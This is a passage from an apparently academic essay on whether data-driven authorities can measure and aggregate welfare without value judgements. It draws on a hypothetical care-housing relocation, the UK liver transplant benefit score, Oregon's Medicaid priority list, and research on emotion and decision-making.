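Stated preferences had problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own ratings, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Whether such a feed is better for its reader depends on what is good for people, which clicks and ratings cannot establish.

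The city might likewise have sensor data showing that a resident watches television for nine hours a day. That doesn't show that she values television most, or that she would be just as well off watching it in care housing.

### The relocation case in WELLBYs

To calculate how many WELLBYs the city would gain by moving the 700 residents who refused, one has to add some assumptions to the forecast:

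- Each of them would live another 5 years at home, or 6.5 years in care housing.
- Their life satisfaction would average 7 at home and 7.4 in care housing.
- The average gains in the forecast apply to people who move against their will.
- A year in which someone is dead counts as 0.
- A point of satisfaction has the same value for everyone, at every part of the scale, and in every year.

Staying at home gives each resident 5 × 7 = 35 WELLBYs. Moving gives her 6.5 × 7.4 = 48.1, which is 13.1 more. For 700 people the gain is 9,170 WELLBYs, or about £119 million at HM Treasury's rate. A purely data-driven authority that measured welfare in WELLBYs would presumably order the move. The Treasury would not decide on this total alone, since it tells officials that a single summary figure is not enough to judge value for money.

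Of the 13.1 WELLBYs gained per resident, 11.1 come from the additional year and a half of life, and only 2 come from greater satisfaction during the five years that the resident would have lived anyway. The 11.1 figure assumes that death counts as 0, which the definition of a WELLBY doesn't settle. If a life with a satisfaction of 5 is no better than being dead, the gain falls to 5.6 WELLBYs per resident and 3,920 in total.

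The assumption about forced moves is also doubtful, because the city's data probably come from people who chose care housing and may have been happy to leave home. Britain's main survey of life satisfaction samples over 300,000 adults a year but excludes people in care homes, so it would not help much. HM Treasury also cites research suggesting that people sometimes prefer a worse outcome reached fairly to a better one reached unfairly. Still, if death counts as 0, satisfaction in care housing would have to fall from 7.4 to below about 5.4 before staying at home scored higher. That is a large drop compared with the half a point or so that the Anglian Water study attributed to a sewage flood inside the home. The WELLBY calculation could therefore still support moving the residents even if they resented it a good deal.

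Now suppose that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The city could measure this with the technique behind the QALY weights, by asking each resident how many years at home she would value as much as 6.5 years in care housing. Suppose the average answer among the 700 is 4. Since staying gives them 5 years at home, they would each lose the equivalent of one year at home on average by moving, or 700 years in total.

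The answer of 4 is invented, but it affects only the size of the loss. A consistent resident who understands the forecast and still prefers her 5 years at home must answer below 5. So on this measure the move is bad for all 700, although the forecast is the same.

The city might reply that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, which HM Treasury also accepts. This would be a good reply to a resident who refuses because she expects to be miserable, but not to one who accepts the forecast and wants to stay home anyway. To answer her, the city would have to assume that satisfaction matters more to her welfare than getting what she wants.

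### Alexandrova's mixed claims

Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Her examples include "moving to care housing improves old people's well-being" and the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. A scientist can test either claim, but only after deciding what to count as well-being.

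The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid making the value judgement themselves. In the city's case, a scientist could make a conditional claim, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, then moving to care housing improves it." Philosophers or voters could then decide whether well-being is life satisfaction.

Alexandrova has two main objections. The first is that value judgements arise throughout a study, such as when a researcher decides what counts as healthy parental involvement. The second is that scientists learn about values from their work. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. If scientists left values to others, this knowledge would go unused. Nagel's approach would not be enough for the city anyway, because the city cannot act on a conditional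 claim without deciding whether to accept the condition.

Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. One is imposition, when researchers use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgement. She quotes a Treasury economist who told a British civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

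She proposes three rules to guard against these dangers. Scientists should state the value judgements behind their measures. They should then check whether their finding holds on the other conceptions of well-being that people accept, because disagreement about well-being doesn't matter for a finding that holds on all of them. If it doesn't hold, they should bring the choice of measure to a public deliberation that includes scholars of well-being, the researchers, the officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. Her example is a consultation by Britain's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012, which led to a national measure that includes life satisfaction and happiness as well as life expectancy and education.

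The city would fail the second rule, because the move is good for the 700 in WELLBYs but bad for them on the desire-based measure. It would therefore have to deliberate with the residents about which measure to use before claiming to know what was good for them. Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work. Even after a good one, a minority might still reject the majority's choice of life satisfaction, and a vote cannot make it the right measure of what is good for them. But her proposal would at least stop the city from presenting a value judgement as a finding. Adopting it also means giving up the idea that evidence and logic alone can identify what is good for people.

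### Do the numbers on the scale mean anything?

Even if the residents agreed to use life satisfaction, the city would have to treat their answers as quantities. A resident who answers 8 is presumably more satisfied than she would be at 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies of well-being typically assume that the steps are equal and that a one-point change means the same for everybody.

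Suppose two residents at home both rate their satisfaction 7, and two in care housing rate theirs 5 and 10. The averages are 7 at home and 7.5 in care housing. But the steps near the top of the scale may be smaller than the rest, so that a 10 represents a satisfaction of 8 on a scale with equal steps, while 5 and 7 stay the same. The average in care housing is then 6.5, below the 7 at home. This rescaling keeps all the answers in the same order, so the answers alone can't rule it out.

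Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that this problem is very general. Surveys sort people into ordered categories such as "very happy" and "pretty happy", but happiness presumably also varies within each category. A common statistical method for comparing two groups assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each. Bond and Lang prove that this method cannot establish which group is happier on average unless the two curves have exactly the same spread. If the spreads differ, one can reverse the ranking by assuming a particular lognormal distribution, which is skewed, instead. Roughly, stretching the top of the scale raises the relative average of the group with more variation, and compressing the top lowers it.

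Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known results from happiness research, including findings about marriage, children, disability, and age. They could not establish any of them without assuming how happiness is distributed. One result especially relevant to the city concerns Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang found that whether the programme raised happiness depends on whether happiness has a normal or a lognormal distribution.

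In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply that many reversals may be less of a threat than they look. They derive a simple test for whether relabelling the scores, while keeping their order, could reverse a result from the most common kind of regression. Sometimes no relabelling could. For example, if two residents at home answer 6 and 8, and two in care housing answer 7 and 9, care housing has the higher average however the scores are spaced. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that when a result passes their test, reversals of the kind Bond and Lang propose become speculative. Such a reversal has to rely on differences between people who gave the same answer, and the survey doesn't record those differences.

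A reversal can also be mathematically possible but implausible, for example if it requires the step from 9 to 10 to be a hundred times as large as the step from 4 to 5. Satisfaction surveys therefore still have some value despite Bond and Lang's result. But along with the average gain of 0.4, the city should publish the full distribution of answers and say how uneven the scale's steps would have to be for the gain to disappear.

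### Adding up welfare across people

Suppose, finally, that the city can measure each resident's welfare perfectly. It still has to decide how to combine the results for different people. Imagine two residents, Ines and Walter, and three options that lead to different levels of welfare:

| Option | Ines | Walter | Sum | Sum of square roots | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 10 | 12 | 4.58 | 8 |
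| B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 4.65 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 0 |

Someone who wants the largest total chooses A. Someone who gives priority to the worse off thinks that a gain matters more the lower a person's welfare is. One way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, which favours B. Someone who cared only about equality would choose C, even though Walter is worse off there than in B and Ines is no better off. Most egalitarians also care about how well people are doing, so they would probably reject C, but then they have to decide how much weight to give equality. These people disagree even though they all use the same measurements of Ines and Walter and make no mistakes in arithmetic.

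WELLBY totals use the simple sum. What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes this as the classical utilitarian approach, in which every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable. HM Treasury lets officials give more weight to money that goes to poorer people, because an extra pound does more for a poor person's welfare than for a rich person's. The weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3, so a pound for a group with half the national median income counts as about £2.46. This weighting is compatible with treating a unit of welfare as equally important whoever gets it, so it doesn't give priority to the worse off in the sense that favours option B.

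The choice matters for the 700 residents because very different outcomes could produce the same average gain of 0.4 points. Everyone might gain 0.4, or 600 might gain a full point each while the other 100 lose 3.2 points each. If they all live equally long, the WELLBY total is also the same. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could consider the second outcome much worse, especially if those 100 residents were already the least satisfied.

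## Value judgements inside rationing formulas

A city official who chooses between counting everyone's welfare equally and giving more weight to the worse off can see that she is making a value judgement. Other value judgements, such as how sure an analyst should be before reporting a result or how many years a forecast should cover, look more like technical details. They can determine who lives when a health service rations care, using a formula to choose whom to treat first because it can't treat everyone at once.

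### How much evidence is enough

Many scientists and philosophers accept some version of the *value-free ideal*. On this view, ethical and political values may influence which questions scientists study, which experiments they may perform and how governments use the results, but scientists should set those values aside when judging whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. A purely data-driven authority needs something like this ideal to be achievable, because it claims to reach its verdicts from evidence and logic alone.

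The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't achieve it:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
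5. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. It makes sense to demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

*Inductive risk* is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the harm of wrongly accepting it, and R the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The expected harm of accepting it is (1 − p) × A, and the expected harm of rejecting it is p × R. If correct decisions do no harm, accepting is the better choice when:

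p > A / (A + R)

Suppose the city's analysts estimate a probability of 0.8 that a particular resident would live longer in care housing. One official thinks that uprooting her needlessly would be nine times as bad as leaving her at home when the move would have lengthened her life. That official's threshold for moving her is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so the evidence is too weak to act on. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and would move her. The officials reach different decisions from the same evidence only because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

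In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by pointing out that scientists face such choices long before they accept or reject a final hypothesis. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Calling them cancerous raises more false alarms, which may lead to needless regulation, while calling them benign misses more real tumours, which may leave people exposed to a poison.

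Douglas thinks values can help scientists settle how much evidence is enough, but they are not themselves evidence. A pathologist who dislikes the chemical industry must not report a tumour in a healthy liver. Likewise, the residents can't use inductive risk to dismiss the city's forecast just because they don't want to move.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher and probability theorist, denied Rudner's first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on that probability. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the right threshold for calling it safe differs between the two. A scientist who doesn't know how people will use a result can't choose one threshold that suits every use, but she can still report the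 probability.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. His argument isn't fully convincing, because Jeffrey can say that being 80% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence.

Douglas's example of the slides is a better answer. Pathologists have to classify the slides before anyone can calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer. In principle, they could give a probability for each slide, and statisticians could carry that uncertainty through to the final result. But researchers also have to choose which animals to study, which readings to discard and which statistical model to use. They can and should report some of the uncertainty these choices create, but nobody can report all of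 it.

Jeffrey's proposal wouldn't help a data-driven authority even if it worked perfectly. Like Ernest Nagel's conditional claims about well-being, it leaves the value judgement to whoever acts on the result, in this case the city.

### Britain's formula for donor livers

A British formula for allocating livers shows how much a single technical choice can matter. The UK does not have enough donated livers for everyone who needs one. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began to offer many of them through a national computer ranking. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

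The ranking covers most livers from donors who die of a brain injury. These donors provide about half of all donated livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity. The most urgent patients and some special groups have priority. For most other adults, the computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient that go into the score, including age and blood test results, and 6 about the donor.

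Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. For each day in that period, a statistical model estimates the probability that the patient will be alive, and the computer adds up the probabilities. A day on which she has a 50% chance of being alive counts as half a day. Five years contain about 1,826 days, so neither prediction can be higher than that.

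In 2024 researchers published estimates of how the score treats patients of different ages. They used the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, all ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, and added synthetic data where the model needed them. Older and younger patients had equally severe disease by the standard measures. The median predictions, in days, were:

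| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |
| Reported median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. In both rows, older patients score almost twice as high. Some of them could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum criterion for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become extremely ill to reach such a score.

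The older group's advantage comes almost entirely from the prediction without a transplant, where the two groups differ by 598 days. With a transplant they differ by only 26 days, because the five-year limit leaves out the decades that a successful transplant could give a 30-year-old.

Suppose that Anna, who is 30, would live 2.4 years without a liver transplant and 30 years with one. George, who is 65, would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. A transplant would give Anna 27.6 extra years and George 11.3. If the computer counts only the first five years, Anna gains 2.6 years and George gains 4.3, so George gets the liver.

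In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report that a patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The designers had chosen five years because they had good data for that period but not for a longer one. Since most patients do about equally well in the first five years after a transplant, Narayanan and colleagues argue that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one.

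A longer horizon might not put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who didn't, over a longer period. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for ages 30 to 49, 6.3 for ages 50 to 69, and 3.7 for ages 70 and over. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The method also stops counting years at some point, which could again understate the gain for the youngest. But the figures are a reason to be careful with examples like Anna's.

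### The case for the score

The score's defenders can say that George needs the liver more urgently. The formula compares having a transplant now with never having one, but if Anna doesn't get this liver, she would usually wait for another. If George gets this one and Anna gets one next year, both may live.

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* quotes Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, who similarly argues that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list, so livers go to those most in need. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, said that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, making a successful operation less likely, and that some die. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

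The designers also had evidence that the scheme would save lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how they simulated three ways of ranking the same patients: by expected survival without a transplant, by expected survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life under each method, and chose to rank patients by the difference. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

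This is good evidence that the new system as a whole did better than the old one at first, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the score. Britain moved from regional to national offering at the same time, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped. The early fall in deaths may not have lasted. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of listing ranged from 6% to 12% across the periods since 2018, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The later periods include the pandemic, so they don't show the effect of the scheme alone.

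Even perfect evidence that the scheme reduces deaths would not settle what it should aim for. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that British policy is to judge a scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list rather than from the day of the transplant. That choice, which makes deaths on the list count against the scheme, is easy to defend but is still a value judgement.

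### The review of the liver scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant later commissioned a review of the scheme. The British Liver Trust helped to consult people who had received a liver, people waiting for one, and their families. The review also asked doctors, nurses and the public for their views. In the material it gave respondents, the Trust described three possible goals:

- **Need:** give the liver to the sickest patient.
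- **Utility:** give it to the patient who would live longest after the transplant.
- **Benefit:** give it to the patient whose life it would lengthen most.

The Trust told respondents that these goals can't all be given equal weight, because each would lead to a different person being chosen. It also explained that time spent waiting doesn't affect most patients' scores, because research showed that counting it doesn't help to achieve any of the three goals. That research can't show whether someone who has waited three years has a claim to go before someone who joined last month, because giving priority to people who have waited longer is a fourth goal.

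Seven patient organisations sent a joint response in April 2025, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for a review of how the score treats age, a clear public explanation of how it is calculated, and some weight for patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work or do much besides nap on the sofa. The score counts each of those days as a full success because the patient was alive.

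In September the review presented draft recommendations in two webinars, one for patient charities and the other for patients, carers, donor families and the public. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) advertised both. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that is often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. Its written reply, PSC Support's *NLOS*, describes the draft's main proposals. The new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and its score should reflect need, including quality of life. Patients should be able to appeal against their priority. The calculation should also be simpler, with a tool that lets people work out their own score.

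The review committee had completed its recommendations by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced an implementation phase led by Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford but gave no start date for the replacement scheme. PSC Support had complained that earlier agreed changes had waited more than five years for implementation.

### Oregon's priority list

Oregon faced a similar problem in 1990, with money instead of livers. The state wanted Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover everyone below the federal poverty line. To afford this, it planned to cover fewer treatments. A commission would rank pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature would pay for as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top.

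For its first draft, the commission used this formula, in which a lower number meant a higher priority:

Priority number = cost of treatment / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

This is close to a cost per quality-adjusted life year. The commission estimated the gain on a scale from 0 to 1, using a telephone survey in which Oregonians rated different symptoms and limitations. The draft had more than 1,600 entries, and some of the rankings caused an outcry. Capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman within hours if untreated, and splints for a painful jaw joint ranked just above removing an inflamed appendix.

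For the first pair, the commission estimated that capping a tooth cost about $38 and produced a gain of 0.08 for 4 years, or 0.32 units. It estimated that surgery for an ectopic pregnancy cost about $4,015 and produced a gain of 0.71 for 48 years, or about 34 units. Both treatments therefore cost a little under $120 a unit. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth, and according to the formula that would do almost exactly as much good as saving the woman.

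In *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, the physician David Hadorn (1991) argued that the formula conflicted with the *rule of rescue*, the ethicist Albert Jonsen's name for the duty people feel to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, with little regard to the cost. A formula that adds up small benefits cannot account for such a duty. Hadorn thought more accurate numbers would not have solved the problem, because the public would reject any list that ranked minor treatments above saving lives. His argument does not settle whether such reactions should carry weight.

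David Eddy (1991), a physician and expert on evaluating medical treatments, replied in *Oregon's Methods* that cost-effectiveness analysis had not had a fair trial, because the commission had crude data on costs and benefits and had grouped very different patients under single headings. Tengs and colleagues (1996) found strong support for this in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*. A good ranking by cost-effectiveness should correlate strongly with published cost-effectiveness estimates, but Oregon's had almost no correlation with them (−0.08).

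Eddy was probably right that the draft list can't show that the public rejects cost-effectiveness, because its rankings had almost no relation to cost-effectiveness. But Hadorn was right about the formula. With perfect data, ectopic pregnancy might have moved up hundreds of places, but some other expensive life-saving treatment could still have ranked below a cheap minor one. Better data can't determine whether enough capped teeth can outweigh a life, so someone would have to make that judgement.

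The commission stopped using the formula as its main method. For the 1991 list, it grouped treatments into 17 categories, such as care that prevents death and leads to full recovery. It ranked the categories using its own judgement and the values people had expressed at public meetings. Commissioners then moved individual treatments that still seemed out of place. Cost had much less influence on the result.

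The federal government rejected Oregon's plan in August 1992, saying it would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly because the list still drew on the survey about quality of life. Suppose two people each need an operation to survive, and each would then live for 30 years. If one uses a wheelchair and her life is given a weight of 0.6 based on the survey, saving her counts as 18 units of benefit, while saving the other person counts as 30. Oregon removed the survey results and revised the list. The federal government approved the new plan in March 1993, and coverage began the next year.

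American officials wanted quality-of-life ratings taken out of a rationing formula, while British patients wanted them put in. The ratings affect different parts of the calculation in the two cases. A liver patient who feels terrible while waiting has more to gain from a transplant, so counting quality of life raises her priority. It lowers the priority of a person who seems to have less to gain because they will still have a disability after treatment. To decide whether quality of life belongs in a formula, people have to look at whom it would help or harm and judge whether that is fair.

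### Removing a value judgement and hiding it

A government can sometimes remove a value judgement from a decision by finding an option that is better by every standard people accept. If a new way of allocating livers reduced deaths and lengthened lives in every age group, nobody would have to compare Anna's years with George's. But when one group gains at another's expense, the government has to choose whose standard to use, and that choice is hidden if the standard is built into a formula and nobody states it.

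The liver scheme's computer ranks patients as if a young woman's sixth year after a transplant were worthless, though nobody involved has to believe that. The ranking results from a decision about which data to use. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people looking for unfairness in an algorithm pay too much attention to the inputs and too little to the quantity it predicts. The scheme's public material listed inputs such as age prominently, but much of the harm to younger patients came from the five-year limit, which would remain even if age were removed from the inputs.

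Some faults in a formula are factual. The original survival model wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. A 2022 revision was meant to correct the error. Longer follow-up could also improve the predictions of how long Anna and George would live after a transplant. But it cannot establish whether the liver should go to the person who would gain the most years from it or the person who would die soonest without it.

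The value judgements are more explicit in other parts of the scheme. Some patients have a liver problem that seriously affects their lives but that a survival score doesn't capture well. The computer therefore uses a random draw to give these patients a 10% chance of being offered each liver that reaches the main adult list, in order of waiting time. The 10% reflects their share of new patients on the list, and anyone who thinks it is too low or too high can dispute that figure directly.

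An advantage of formulas over a surgeon's unrecorded judgement is that they can make value judgements easier to find, provided that the people who run them publish enough for outsiders to test. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been waiting for a liver since 2021, found out how much her age counted against her by using a web app that calculated the score. She could not have checked a surgeon's private reasoning this way.

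British children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported on 2 December that NHS Blood and Transplant would give children much higher priority from the following week. It said doctors and families had objected that children waited five times longer than adults. The waiting times were facts, but concluding from them that the old rule was wrong also required a judgement about what children are owed.

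The city could make its formula easier to challenge by publishing how many years its forecast covers, how sure it has to be before it orders a move, and how bad it considers each kind of mistake. A resident who objected could then tell whether she was disputing the forecast or the city's priorities.

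## Whether emotional judgements are errors or information

A resident may accept the city's forecast and its priorities and still say she dreads moving out of her house. Step 4 of the argument for data-driven authority treats feelings like hers as errors whenever they oppose the authority's verdict. Before accepting that step, we need to know whether emotions can be right or wrong, and how reliable they are.

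### Three accounts of emotion

The American psychologist William James held that an emotion is a person's awareness of changes in her own body. On his view, the resident's dread is her experience of a racing heart and a tight stomach. It has a cause, as a headache does, but it doesn't represent the move as good or bad. An official who agreed with James therefore couldn't count her dread as an objection to the move or as an error. He could still count it as a harm, because dread is unpleasant, and perhaps offer her a sedative to relieve it.

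James's account does not easily explain why people ask for reasons for an emotion. If the resident learns that the city sent her the relocation letter by accident, her dread of moving no longer makes sense, but nothing she could learn would make a headache unreasonable.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements of value. The legal scholar Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, illustrates her view with grief, which is the accurate judgement for someone who has lost a person she values. On this account, the resident's dread includes the judgements that her home is an important part of her life and that the move threatens it. Either judgement could be false, so the official may criticise her dread, but he has to say what is wrong with it rather than discount it merely for being an emotion.

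One difficulty for Nussbaum is that emotions can persist against a person's own judgement. A passenger who sincerely believes that flying is safe may still be terrified at take-off. If fear is a judgement of danger, the passenger believes both that she is safe and that she is in danger, but she seems less confused than someone who holds contradictory beliefs.

The philosopher Christine Tappolet avoids this problem by treating emotions as perceptions of value. A flight can go on seeming dangerous to a passenger who knows it is safe, just as two lines can go on looking unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. On Tappolet's view, the resident's dread is evidence that the move would be bad for her. The official should give it weight, as he would a witness's report, unless he has reason to think that she is a poor observer or was observing in bad conditions.

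Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology, argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice ethical features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it and whether others get all the benefits.

Critics reply that people are expected to justify their emotions but not their perceptions. Nobody asks a woman to justify seeing a red cup as red, but people do ask her to justify being afraid of a dog, and "because I'm afraid of it" is no answer. The philosopher Michael Brady concludes that an emotion is valuable mainly because it draws a person's attention to something and prompts her to look for reasons. That would make the resident's dread weaker evidence than Tappolet thinks, though the official would still have a reason to ask what prompted it.

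So only James's account lets an official disregard emotions as a class, and even then the official can't call them errors. Nussbaum and Tappolet allow that a particular emotion can be wrong. How often emotions are wrong, and about what, is partly an empirical question.

### Feelings about large numbers

Some of the best-known evidence against emotional judgement concerns how people respond to quantity. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

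Psychologists call this *scope neglect*, a failure to adjust one's valuation to the size of what is at stake. Daniel Kahneman suggested that it happens because people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and name a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel. The picture is the same whether the oil kills 2,000 birds or 200,000.

The survey's wording may have led some people to think that all three losses were slight, because it described 200,000 birds as about 2% of the population and the smaller numbers as less than 1%. Other surveys have found that people pay more to prevent larger losses, though often not in proportion. But where scope neglect does occur, it is an error by the standards of the people who commit it, because almost anyone who saw all three questions side by side would agree that saving 200,000 birds is much better than saving 2,000.

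The *identifiable-victim effect* is people's tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help many people described only by statistics. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested it in 2007 by paying people $5 for an unrelated task and then inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

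In another experiment, the researchers first taught some participants about the effect. These participants gave much less to the girl than others did ($1.36 instead of $2.83), but hardly any more to the statistical victims ($1.26 instead of $1.17). Thinking about their bias made people more consistent by making them less generous to the girl. Anyone who believes that the participants gave too little to the millions of statistical victims will not consider this an improvement in their judgement.

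The effect is also smaller than these figures suggest. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined the results of many experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05. A later attempt to replicate one of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 participants found no effect.

This evidence is a good reason for a government not to divide money between large groups on compassion alone. It may also count against the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save an identifiable person whatever the cost. In the relocation case, the evidence applies mainly to officials. A councillor who has watched one resident cry may forget the other 999, including some who would be much better off in care housing. The resident who dreads losing her own home isn't estimating a large quantity, so scope neglect is no reason to distrust her.

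### Patients who reasoned well and decided badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who felt less emotion and seemed to make worse decisions, the opposite of what we would expect if emotions mainly got in the way. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could list the options in a social problem and predict their consequences. But he lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture, went bankrupt and divorced. He described all this without distress, and Damasio came to think that his lack of feeling explained his bad decisions.

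Such patients have damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. A 2022 review, *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, describes people with damage there as keeping average intelligence and memory but making daily decisions that work against their long-term interests.

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When an option has turned out badly before, thinking of it again produces an unpleasant bodily feeling that steers a person away from it. Without such feelings, a person has to reason through every option and may never settle on a good one.

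Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the hypothesis with the Iowa Gambling Task. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing how the decks differ. According to Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, the first ten cards of each deck pay as follows:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
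| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players at first favoured A and B, which have the larger wins, but gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing A and B. The researchers also measured tiny changes in the players' sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players showed these changes as they chose, while the patients' readings stayed low. The researchers concluded that unconscious feelings guide healthy people towards the better decks before they know which decks are better.

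Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. The original researchers had asked players only vague, open-ended questions. Maia and McClelland gave 20 players a much more detailed questionnaire and found that they knew early on which decks were better, so they may not have needed unconscious feelings to choose well. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah raised another doubt in 2005. In the standard game, decks A and B look good at first, so players have to unlearn a preference for them. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

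Chiu and colleagues later reanalysed the choices of Maia and McClelland's 40 healthy players. If good gut feelings or a good understanding of the odds had guided these players, they should have avoided decks A and B equally. But they drew from B, with its rare, huge loss, 22 to 27 times on average, and from A only about 14 times. They seemed to like frequent wins more than they minded losing money in the long run. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the data support neither side of the original debate.

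*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 review, defends Damasio's hypothesis. It points out that other kinds of evidence also support the hypothesis, and that critics wrongly assume somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. A conscious feeling of unease about deck B would still be a somatic marker.

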